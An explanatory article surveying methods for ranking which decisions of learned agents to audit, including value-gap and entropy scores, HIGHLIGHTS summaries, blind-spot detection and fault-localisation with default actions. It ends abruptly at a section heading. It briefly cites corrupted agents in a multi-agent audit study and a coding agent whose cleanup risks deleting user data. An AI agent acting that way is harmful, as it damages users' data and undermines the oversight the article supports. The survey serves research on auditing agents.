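# Choosing which decisions of a learned agent to audit first

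## What it means to audit an agent's decisions

A learned agent is a program that acts by a rule it acquired in training, usually stored in a neural network, instead of by instructions a programmer wrote. Game-playing programs, self-driving cars and robot arms can be learned agents, as can assistants in which a large language model searches the web, runs code or sends messages. Auditing an agent's decisions means examining the choices it has made, or would make, and judging whether they are right.

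Nobody can examine every decision an agent makes. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods et al., 2024) describes an analyst who has to work out why an agent failed from a history of thousands or even millions of time steps, with a choice at each. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, reports that checking one long task by an agent that operates a desktop computer can mean looking for details across hundreds of screenshots and action logs. People seem to check less on complex tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of an outside program by a model) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

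An auditor therefore has an audit budget, the number of decisions he or she can examine. This budget can be very small. To show people how a driving policy behaves, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the 10% that scored highest for importance, sorted those into ten groups of similar situations and showed the top one from each group. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, write the budget as a formal constraint. Several language-model agents work together while another model audits some of their outputs, and the set S of audited outputs may have at most B members (|S| ≤ B). On a set of coordination puzzles, corrupted agents lowered the average score from 0.82 to 0.44. Inspecting agents in every round raised it to 0.84 and used 65,800 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and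 writes), while auditing selected points raised it to 0.82 and used 54,500. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use "audit" to mean an estimate of how well an agent will perform overall, and their budget counts trial runs.

A small audit budget can still be useful because most decisions hardly affect the outcome. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. They stopped it at 294 points across 70 tasks, drew alternative actions at each point, and let the agent finish from there. The final reward barely changed at more than half of the points, but at about 10% it varied widely, with a standard deviation above 0.4. An auditor who picked 30 of these points at random would expect more than 15 to have almost no effect on the reward and about three to affect it strongly.

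### States, actions and values

For a robot that carries parcels through a hospital, the *state*, s, is the robot's situation, including where it stands, which way it faces and what lies ahead. An *action*, a, is something it can do in that state, such as turn left, go straight or turn right. The *policy*, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A *decision* is one choice of action in one state. For a language model, the action may be a token, a sentence or a longer step. A *run* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Many papers call it a trajectory or an episode.

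After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number r that measures how good the result was. The *return* is the total over the run, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else, its expected return is its chance of delivering the parcel.

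The *value* of a state, V(s) = E[R | s₀ = s], is the expected return if the robot starts there and follows its policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a) = E[R | s₀ = s, a₀ = a], is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The value of a state is the average of its action values weighted by the policy's probabilities, V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), where the sum is over actions. Huang and colleagues define Q assuming the robot acts optimally after action a, instead of following its policy, which gives different numbers whenever the policy is imperfect.

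In an open hall, the robot might choose each of its three actions with probability 1/3, and each might leave a 0.90 chance of delivery, so the state's value V is 0.90. At the top of a staircase, it turns left with probability 0.98 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.01. Turning left has an action value of 0.95, going straight (down the stairs) 0, and turning right 0.50, so V is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.936. The two states have nearly the same value, but the robot's choice of action affects its chance of delivery only at the stairs.

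The *entropy* of the policy's action distribution measures, in bits, how evenly the policy spreads its probability: H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s). It is 1.58 bits in the hall, the most that three actions allow, and 0.16 at the stairs. Here low entropy marks the state that matters, and Huang and colleagues use it to find such states. Their training method rewarded the policy for acting randomly, so entropy became low only where randomness would reduce its return. In the search agent that Shen and colleagues studied, the states with the most effect on the outcome had *higher* entropy. They attribute this to consequential choices tending to be hard ones, where the model divides its probability between several plausible options. An auditor who uses the same entropy score for both kinds of agent may therefore rank the states of one in reverse order.

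Entropy is one example of an *importance score*, which is any number that an auditor uses to rank decisions or states. A state whose score passes a chosen threshold is a *critical state*.

### Four questions behind a ranking

The "importance" of a decision can mean how much the choice affects the outcome, how likely the agent is to choose wrongly, how bad an error would be, or whether examining the decision would reveal or prevent the error. Much confusion comes from treating these as the same thing.

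How much a decision matters is a poor guide to whether the agent gets it wrong. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong and a weak policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the top tenth of states by importance, the two policies agreed on 80% of actions, and they disagreed mostly in less important states. Both seem to have learned the most important choices early in training. An error can also be likely but harmless. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot arm that strays a little while reaching towards a cube can usually correct itself later. An equally small error while the gripper lines up with the cube can ruin the grasp, even though that moment looks uneventful.

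How bad an error would be depends on things that the reward may leave out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes among its illustrations a coding session in which the agent's cleanup routine risks deleting data that the user wanted to keep. If the program passes its tests either way, losing the data has no effect on the measured outcome. In the opposite case, a poor query may determine whether the search agent can name the university that a writer's husband attended, but the only damage is one wrong answer to a trivia question. Permanent actions seem rare. Anthropic's model classed 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls as apparently irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

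An audit would miss some errors, and finding others would not help. Sun and colleagues altered software so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed every existing test, so an auditor who relied on those tests would miss the change. Errors are also harder to find in long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models that judged the steps of other agents, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by between 11 and 22 points on the longest quarter of the runs. Even a visible failure may be impossible to fix. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) intervened at every step but the last of 1,864 runs and recorded whether the result improved. They then ranked 14 measures of the model's uncertainty by how well each identified failing runs, and again by how well each identified the steps where intervening helped. The two rankings had a correlation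 of −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other. Interventions also lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

The four questions fit into one product. Let p be the chance of a wrong choice, Δ the amount by which a wrong choice raises the chance of failure, C the cost of that failure and d the chance that an examiner catches the error in time. Examining the decision then saves p × Δ × C × d on average, provided that a caught error costs nothing. With invented figures for the hospital robot:

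| Decision | p | Δ | C | d | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way to turn at the stairs | 0.02 | 0.70 | €1,000 | 0.90 | €12.60 |
| Which path to take across the hall | 0.67 | 0 | €20 | 0.90 | €0 |
| Which door to deliver to | 0.05 | 0.90 | €20 | 0.90 | €0.81 |
| How hard to grip a fragile parcel | 0.10 | 0.30 | €1,000 | 0.05 | €1.50 |

The decision in the hall is the most likely to be wrong, and the one at the stairs is the least likely. The decision at the door has the largest effect on the outcome. The choice of grip has the largest expected loss, €30 compared with €14 at the stairs, but watching the recording is close to useless for auditing it because crushed contents don't show on camera.

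Engineers have multiplied such ratings for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s, a team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail and, as ASQ's *FMEA* explains, ranks them by seriousness, frequency and ease of detection. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* describes the product of the three ratings as a risk priority number. The analogy is imperfect because those teams start from a list of failures, whereas an auditor starts from decisions, most of them harmless, and so has to ask about influence as well. An error that the existing checks would miss also deserves more attention, but only if the auditor would catch it. ASQ warns that a lack of data often makes the ratings unreliable, and auditors of agents rarely have more data. Most methods in the literature estimate only one of the four factors.

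### What access each kind of method needs

Which factors an auditor can estimate depends largely on the information available. A record of the agent's actions is the minimum. It is enough to rate severity, since the kind of action, such as an email to a customer, is a good indication of whether anyone can undo it. But it is a poor basis for judging influence. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) stresses that a human supervisor sees only the single path that the agent proposes and has to imagine where the alternatives would have led. A record that also includes the probability of each possible action is somewhat better, because the auditor can calculate entropy directly from it. Companies that keep their models' weights private often withhold those probabilities, so *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long tasks, covers only open-weight models.

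An auditor can use action values (Q) to compare the options in a state directly, for instance by measuring the gap between the best action and the average one. Some training methods already produce an estimate of Q, and the auditor needs only its outputs. Huang and colleagues found scores from Q more reliable than scores from entropy, because a policy trained with a bonus for randomness may learn to look random in ways unrelated to the task. However, the estimate of Q is a learned network and can be wrong.

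An auditor who can run the environment again doesn't have to trust an estimate. Without looking inside the policy, Pouget and colleagues start fresh runs, replace some of the policy's choices with a simple default action and see which runs still succeed. To measure the effect of one particular decision, the auditor has to return to the moment the agent made it. According to Grushin and colleagues, this requires either that the auditor can save and reload the state, or that the environment is deterministic, so that replaying the same actions from the start leads to the same place. If neither condition holds, their method cannot produce an estimate. Simulators and sandboxed software usually meet at least one of these conditions, but a hospital corridor full of people does not. Even when the method is possible, it can take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues needed about 82,000 continuations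 for 1,864 runs.

The most demanding methods require a model of the environment, meaning an explicit list of states and actions with the probability of every transition. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with a formal definition of safety. For every state, the method computes the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have. It then queries the agent in the states where the agent's choice makes the most difference, fixes those choices in the model and computes again. If even the lowest probability for a state is high enough, the agent is proven safe from that state without having been tested everywhere. The proof holds for the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

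### Judging a ranking when the true order is unknown

Pouget and colleagues consider the exact order of importance intractable to compute for all but very simple policies, so researchers test rankings indirectly. One common test disturbs the agent in the highest-ranked states and measures how far the return falls. Grushin and colleagues object that this test exposes false alarms but misses critical states that were ranked low. They prefer to compare scores with repeated simulations in which random actions replace the agent's own for a few steps. Pruning also tests the low-ranked decisions, because it replaces them with a default action and performance should drop if any of them was vital. Sun and colleagues instead use known answers, which are changes they planted in the software and objections that real users raised later in a session, hidden from the monitoring model. The objections cover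 only what users noticed. To test whether a ranking helps people, Huang and colleagues showed 60 participants a better and a worse driving policy with similar crash rates. Participants who saw the critical states chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often, while those who saw a minute of ordinary driving or a random selection of states did not. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another, because simulations measure a decision's influence on the return, while tests with planted errors measure whether the examiner finds them.

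## Comparing the value of the available actions

An auditor who has the agent's action values (Q) can score a state by how much those values differ. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this score, and these formulas sometimes rank the same two states in opposite orders.

### Advice on a budget

The idea of using these gaps to allocate a limited budget comes from work on teaching. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a program that had mastered a game teach a second program that was just starting. The teacher watched the student play and could recommend an action, but only a fixed number of times. In their version of Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase it, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times. This is about half the number of moves in one well-played game, and the student trained for hundreds of games.

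The simplest plan is to give all the advice at the start, when the student knows least. Torrey and Taylor compared this with saving advice for states of high importance, which they defined as the gap between the best and the worst action value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The formula comes from a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was. Torrey and Taylor calculated it from the teacher's values instead of the student's, because the teacher had finished learning and its values were a better guide to what matters. VIPER, a method for copying an agent into a decision tree, uses the same gap to identify the states where the tree's accuracy matters most.

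Saving advice for important states helped a little. Torrey and Taylor tried six pairings of teacher and student in Pac-Man. Students learned significantly faster with advice in important states than with early advice in four pairings, and there was no significant difference in the other two. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the one that worked best, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

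In another version, the student announced its next action, and the teacher gave advice only if the state was important and the action was a mistake. In Pac-Man, this consistently beat advice based on importance alone. Without announcements, the teacher could try to predict the student's actions. This worked well when about 80% or more of the predictions were right, but in the pairing where only 61% were right, students did slightly worse than with importance alone. In the product p × Δ × C × d, the value gap estimates Δ × C, the return lost through an error. It does not estimate p, the chance of an error, and the 61% result shows that using a poor estimate of p can be worse than using none.

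### Four ways to measure the gap

The gap between the best and worst action values is the most the agent could lose by choosing one wrong action. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the average value from the best, which gives the expected loss from picking an action at random. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) subtract the second-best value, which gives the smallest loss a wrong action could cause.

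Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the action values. They start from the variance of the return R when the agent picks its next action at random. Some of that variation comes from the pick, and the rest comes from chance and from later decisions. Subtracting the rest leaves the part for which the choice of action is responsible:

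Var[R | s] − E[Var[R | s, a]] = Var[Q(s, a)]

The variance on the right is over the available actions, each with equal weight. Karino and colleagues call a state critical if its variance is in the top 10%.

Suppose an agent has three actions in each of three states, B, C and D:

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Variance | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
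| B | 10, 9, 0 | 10 | 20.2 | 3.67 | 1 |
| C | 10, 1, 0 | 10 | 20.2 | 6.33 | 9 |
| D | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 8.0 | 4.00 | 6 |

B and C tie for first place on best minus worst and on variance. On the other two scores, C is first and B is last, because B has one bad action and C has one good one. An agent that picks at random will do well two times out of three in B but only one time in three in C. Best minus worst and variance do not reflect this difference because subtracting each of B's values from 10 gives C's values (0, 1 and 10), and subtracting every value from the same number changes neither the range nor the variance.

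The right order depends on the errors the auditor expects. Best minus second best suits a competent agent whose errors are mostly choosing the second-best action, which would lose little in B. Best minus average suits an agent that sometimes acts at random, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. If someone might be manipulating the agent into taking the worst possible action, B is as dangerous as C and more dangerous than D.

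The score also depends on how the actions are weighted. At the top of the staircase in the hospital example, the three action values are 0.95, 0 and 0.50. With equal weights, their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.39. Shen and colleagues instead draw actions from the agent's own policy, so likely actions count for more. With the robot's probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the standard deviation is only 0.10. A dangerous staircase therefore gets a lower score when the robot is careful, which is reasonable if the auditor trusts the robot to stay careful.

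The set of available actions can also distort a score. Huber and colleagues first subtracted the worst action's value from the best action's value, using agents that played an Atari version of Pac-Man with nine actions, and it worked poorly. They suspect this was because some actions overlap. "Left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so an agent may rarely try one of them, and its value estimate for that action can be arbitrarily low. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. Because the worst value in a state may then be an accident of training, they switched to subtracting the second-best value.

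That change creates the opposite problem. If "left" and "up-left" are the only escapes from a ghost and work equally well, the best and second-best values are the same and the state scores zero. A similar problem would arise in the maze that Karino and colleagues used, a grid of 121 squares with cliffs down the middle column except for one gap that the agent must cross to reach the goal. The variance score was highest in the gap, where moving up or down ends the run. Moving left from there only adds a short detour, so with a discount factor near 1 the best and second-best values would be almost equal, and the most dangerous square in the maze would get a low score.

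Useless actions can inflate best minus average. Adding ten more actions worth 0 to state B would raise its score from 3.67 to 8.54, although the two good options would still be there. This matters for steering wheels and robot joints, which have a continuous range of settings. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range of a simulated car into 200 actions, and Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 random actions for a simulated walker. In both cases the score depends partly on how much of the range is useless. *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method for summarising an agent's behaviour, has had to be adapted for similar reasons. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains that its definition of importance varies between environments because their available actions differ.

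The best evidence that the variance score finds consequential states is indirect. Karino and colleagues made a learning agent take the best action it knew 95% of the time in critical states and explore more freely elsewhere. In the maze, this agent needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest route, compared with 22,815 for an agent that explored about as much overall but without regard to the state. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, the variance score was high while the paddle still had to reach the ball and low once the paddle was certain to hit it.

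All four formulas evaluate one departure from the policy at a time, because Q assumes the agent returns to its policy after the action. An early wrong turn scores low if the agent could correct it at the next step. Ten errors that each reduce the return by 1 do as much damage together as the worst action in B, but each of those decisions may have a gap of only 1. High scores therefore tend to appear at the last moment. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the important states in one Pac-Man task were those with food directly beside the player, where eating it or moving away makes an immediate difference. These states may not be the intermediate positions the player should aim for. An auditor who wants to know why an agent took a bad route may have to examine states well before the highest-scoring one.

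### Entropy as a substitute for values

Some methods produce a policy without any action values. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) relies on the entropy of the policy for this reason. Huang and colleagues also offer an entropy score, in which a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action distribution falls below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

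Training that rewards return alone can produce an agent that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, even when the others are just as good, and then every state looks critical. The bonus for randomness in Huang and colleagues' training prevents this. Their policies maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

α sets the size of the bonus. For a single decision with fixed action values, the best policy under this objective takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), if the bonus uses natural logarithms. With α = 2, the agent in state B takes its three actions 62%, 38% and 0.4% of the time, for an entropy of 0.99 bits. In C it takes the best action 98% of the time, and the entropy is 0.14 bits. In D the figures are 91% and 0.53 bits. Decisions with lower entropy are ranked as more important, so the order is C, D, B, the same as for best minus second best. B ranks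 last because the agent mostly splits its choices between two good actions, and the entropy barely reflects how disastrous the third action is.

The entropy bonus also explains why Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable. A policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as action clipping. Suppose a car accepts steering commands from −1 to 1 and treats anything below −1 as −1. A policy that must turn sharply can spread its commands over many numbers below −1 and collect the bonus while the car makes the same turn every time. The policy's entropy is then high even though only one turn is acceptable. For language models, researchers often interpret the score in the opposite way.

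### From scores to a summary

A list of high-scoring states is hard for a person to use, because a single frame shows neither how the agent got there nor what happened next. The highest scores may also all come from the same kind of situation. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, addressed both problems by turning the scores into short video clips. Their algorithm uses the gap between best and worst, and in their Pac-Man experiments it worked as follows:

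1. Run the agent in a simulated game and calculate I(s) at each state.
2. Select the state if the summary has fewer than five clips or if I(s) is higher than the lowest score in the summary. If the summary is full, drop the clip with that lowest score.
3. Build a clip of 40 consecutive states around the selected state, including ten that come after it.
4. Wait 50 states before considering another one, so that clips do not overlap.
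5. Repeat until the agent has played 50 games.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the games and stores very little. However, the waiting period can let a moderately important state block a much more important one that follows soon after. An auditor with a complete recording can avoid this by sorting all the states first, as Huber and colleagues later did.

A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds variety by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, instead of the one with the lowest score. If the new state has the higher score, its clip replaces the similar one. Suppose a summary contains two narrow escapes from ghosts, with scores of 90 and 85, and one approach to a power pellet, with a score of 40. Under the original rule, a third escape with a score of 88 would replace the power pellet. Under the new rule, the third escape would replace the escape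 it most resembles if it had the higher score, and the power pellet would stay either way. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people who had to choose which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 participants saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were sometimes misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. The advantage over random clips was significant for only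 one of the three pairs, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

The second experiment, with 48 participants, found a significant advantage over random clips for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but not significantly better in the other two. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose better between the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training when they saw HIGHLIGHTS rather than random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it has left out.

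Huber and colleagues tested the idea again with 133 participants and agents that used deep neural networks. They trained the agents with different rewards, so that one pursued only power pellets, for example, and another avoided ghosts more strongly. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at working out each agent's strategy and choosing the stronger player than those who saw randomly selected states. Adding heat maps of what the agent attended to made little difference in most cases. The method remains a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in its user study.

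These experiments measure whether people can judge an agent as a whole. Finding particular errors is harder, and *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) shows one way that selecting states by importance can hinder it. Two reasonably good agents are likely to assign high importance to the same states and take the same actions in them, as Pouget and colleagues' pole-balancing policies mostly did. Their summaries will then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

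Amitai and Amir instead looked for states in which two agents choose different actions. One agent plays while the other reports what it would have done. Whenever they disagree, the second agent plays on from that point for a few steps, and the simulator then returns it to the place where they parted. The importance of the disagreement is the difference in value between the two states that the agents end up in:

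|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' valuations on a common scale. Looking a few steps ahead removes some false alarms. For example, if one driving agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, each may rate the other's move a serious mistake, even though they soon arrive at the same place.

The researchers tested this on 74 people who compared agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a limited view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half as much training averaged 50,000. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled even when the expert scored about twice as much as the other agent. Amitai and Amir suspect that they were misled by a single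 clip in which the expert jumped back and forth between logs and looked indecisive. With only five clips in a summary, one unrepresentative clip can have a large effect. In a second experiment, 45 people had to identify the differing priorities of highway-driving agents. Disagreements helped significantly in one comparison, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

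### Two driving policies

In their driving study, Huang and colleagues tested when people would take over from an agent, which is closer to what an auditor does. Two policies steered a car past slower traffic. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640. Those rates are nearly the same, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle.

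The 60 participants were in three groups, and each participant saw both policies. The first group saw ten critical states for each policy, each from a different cluster of states with similar representations in the last hidden layer of the policy's network. The second group watched one minute of driving, and the third saw how each policy acted in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

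Only participants who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from B than from A (p = 0.001 across the seven critical situations). The type of preview also interacted significantly with the quality of the policy (p = 0.005), which means that how differently people treated A and B depended on which preview they had seen.

The results for self-reported trust were less clear. Participants who saw critical states tended to rate A above B on all the questions, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the policy were not statistically significant. They did agree significantly more with A's choice of critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). Two of the states B treated as critical were false alarms, and the situations on B's list were simpler overall.

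Participants who saw critical states were also less likely than those in the other groups to take control from either policy, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use critical states as a safety check. Huang and colleagues regard the extra trust as a benefit because these participants were also better at telling the two policies apart. But B fails in at least two of the seven critical situations, so some of the extra trust in B may have been misplaced. The study did not measure whether anyone prevented a crash.

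### Dangers that the agent has not learned

The main objection to all these scores is that the values usually come from the agent under audit. Torrey and Taylor's teacher judged importance with its own, better values. HIGHLIGHTS and the driving study also used a value gap, but took the values from the agent being examined. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important.

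If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its own values cannot directly reveal its mistakes, because the estimated loss from its choice, maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, chosen action), is zero in every state. A score based on the difference between the values of the available actions can still show where the agent estimates that its choice matters a lot. If it correctly estimates that the choice matters at a dangerous junction but ranks the wrong turn highest, the junction gets a high score and a person who looks at it may see the error. The score fails when the agent wrongly estimates that its choice matters little.

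*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over. Its representation of the world has no feature that distinguishes a road with an ambulance from one without.

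Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's network assigns a value of 9 to driving on, 8.8 to slowing down and 8.5 to pulling over. The gap between best and worst is 0.5. When the ambulance comes, the true values might be −20, −15 and 8, a gap of 28. But the network receives the same input as before, so it produces the same three values and the gap is still 0.5. Other formulas, such as best minus average, best minus second best and variance, would not help because they use the same three values. The policy also receives the same input, so its entropy does not change either. An auditor who ranked decisions by any of these measures would reach the ambulance no sooner than an ordinary stretch of road.

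Huang and colleagues reply that a person can notice what is missing. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on a crossing but no red lights, someone who knows how to drive may conclude that the car hasn't learned how important red lights are, and can refuse to use it or be ready to take over at traffic lights. The low score would then be useful evidence, as long as the person compares the agent's list of critical states with their own.

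However, this is difficult for the person. Huang and colleagues accept that he or she must know the task well, which may be realistic for driving but less so for complicated work. The person also has to guess from a handful of examples what the agent would treat as critical. In the driving study, each policy's ten examples represented about 1,000 high-scoring states. Red lights might be absent because the agent does not treat them as critical, because they fell into the same group as a more critical state, or because none came up in the recording. The person can notice that a danger is missing from the examples only if he or she has already thought of it.

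Their other experiment suggests that people often fail to act when an important state is missing from the set they see. It used Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and had 72 participants in six groups. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had built by hand. One set was correct, one lacked an important state, two contained states that should not have counted as critical, and one showed a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

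Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust in the policy, their willingness to use it and their belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001). The missing state had no significant effect on any of these. People who saw the set with the missing state or the set with false alarms were somewhat more inclined to take control in critical moments, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues think participants may have given the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Even so, if people overlook a missing state in Pong, they may well overlook one in a more complex setting such as city traffic.

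A more direct remedy is to get the values, or the judgement of errors, from another source. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Amitai and Amir's method partly does this, since a second agent that has learned about a danger will tend to disagree with one that has not. But two agents trained in the same simulator would both drive past the ambulance, and the summary would omit that state because they agree.

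Ramakrishnan and colleagues use feedback from an expert who can see the true state of the world. They train a separate model on this feedback to predict where the agent is likely to make a serious error. They assume that the agent's blind spots are associated with something it can observe. A self-driving car, for instance, may have no concept of an ambulance but still register a vehicle's size or colour. In two game environments, the model predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and the agent could use it to decide when to ask for help. The expert can correct the agent as it acts or simply demonstrate the task. Corrections are more informative, because an expert who acts differently from the agent in a demonstration may only have chosen another acceptable action.

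One unacceptable action also proves that a state is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one real situation in which the agent's choice is wrong. But acceptable actions, however many, don't rule out a blind spot, because the next situation that looks the same to the agent could involve the ambulance.

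## Replacing a decision with a default action

The value scores miss the ambulance because they rely on the agent's own estimates. An auditor who can rerun the environment can change what the agent does and see how the run ends. If the hospital robot still delivers its parcel when a simple *default action* replaces the one it chose, that choice probably mattered little. Pouget and colleagues use default actions to rank states with a technique programmers developed for finding bugs.

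### From faulty code to important decisions

Spectrum-based fault localisation is a technique for finding the bug in a program that fails some of its tests. A tool runs all the tests and records which lines of code each test executed and whether it passed. A line is suspicious if many failing tests and few passing ones executed it. The programmer then reads the lines in order of suspicion until they find the bug.

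Pouget and colleagues put states in the place of lines of code. The auditor chooses a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for passing, such as keeping the pole up for 200 steps. The ranking then works as follows:

1. Start a run. Each time the agent reaches a state it has not yet visited in that run, give it the default action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise let it follow its policy. If it returns to the state later in the run, apply the same choice again.
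2. Label the run a pass or a failure.
3. After many runs, count four things for each state, using only the runs that visited it: passes and failures with the default action, and passes and failures with the policy's own action.
4. Convert the four counts into a score and sort the states.

If μ is too high, almost every run fails, and if it is too low, the agent rarely takes the default action in most states. Pouget and colleagues used 0.4 for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and 0.2 elsewhere. They did 5,000 runs each for CartPole and MiniGrid, in which an agent has to find the gap in a wall on a small grid. Ranking the states of an Atari game took about half an hour. The altered runs also reach states that the policy would normally avoid, so the ranking includes some of those states too.

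Counting only works if the same state comes up in many runs, and an exact Atari screen may never appear twice. Pouget and colleagues therefore group similar states, which they call state abstraction. They shrink each Atari image to 18 by 14 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness. In CartPole, they round the positions and speeds and drop the minus signs, so that leaning left and leaning right count as the same state. However, their code drops each sign separately, so a pole that leans left and is falling shares a state with one that leans left and is swinging back up, although the first is in much more danger.

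### What counts as a fault

Several formulas turn the counts into a score. A common one is Ochiai's, which for a line of code is

Ochiai = a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf)(a_ef + a_ep))

Here a_ef is the number of failing tests that executed the line, a_nf the number of failing tests that did not, and a_ep the number of passing tests that did. The score is 1 if every failing test executed the line and no passing test did.

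Applying this method to an agent requires deciding what corresponds to executing a faulty line. Pouget and colleagues define e as keeping the policy's action and n as taking the default action. Taken literally, this gives high scores to states where the agent follows its policy and then fails. High scores should instead go to states where the agent takes the default action and then fails, because replacing an important decision should make runs fail. Their appendix does not resolve this, and McNamee and Chockler (2021) repeat the definition in *Causal policy ranking*. But the published CartPole scores are highest when the pole is close to falling, so the experiments probably treated the default action as the fault or did something equivalent.

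Suppose 100 runs visit state A. The agent takes the default action in 20 runs, and 18 of them fail. It keeps its own action in the other 80, and 30 of them fail. Treating the default action as the fault gives A a score of 18/√(48 × 20) = 0.58. State B also has 48 failures, but 9 come from the 20 runs with the default action and 39 from the other 80, so its score is 9/√(48 × 20) = 0.29. The literal definition would rank the two states in the wrong order, giving 0.48 to A and 0.63 to B.

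The table adds two more invented states and a second formula, Tarantula, which compares the share of failures that involved the default action with the share of passes that did.

| State | Failures in 20 runs with the default action | Failures in 80 runs with the policy's action | Difference in failure rate | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 30 | +52.5 points | 0.58 | 0.91 |
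| B | 9 | 39 | −3.75 points | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| C | 19 | 76 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| D | 6 | 4 | +25 points | 0.42 | 0.79 |

In state C, 95% of runs fail whatever the agent does. In D, the default action makes failure six times as likely. Ochiai still ranks C slightly above D because its score also rises with the overall failure rate. Tarantula, which gives 0.50 whenever the default action makes no difference, ranks D well above C. Both formulas can be misleading for rare states. If only five runs visit a state, and the one with the default action happens to be the only one that fails, both formulas give that state the maximum score of 1.

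Pouget and colleagues used these two formulas and two others, because no single formula is best for every program.

### Pruning as a test

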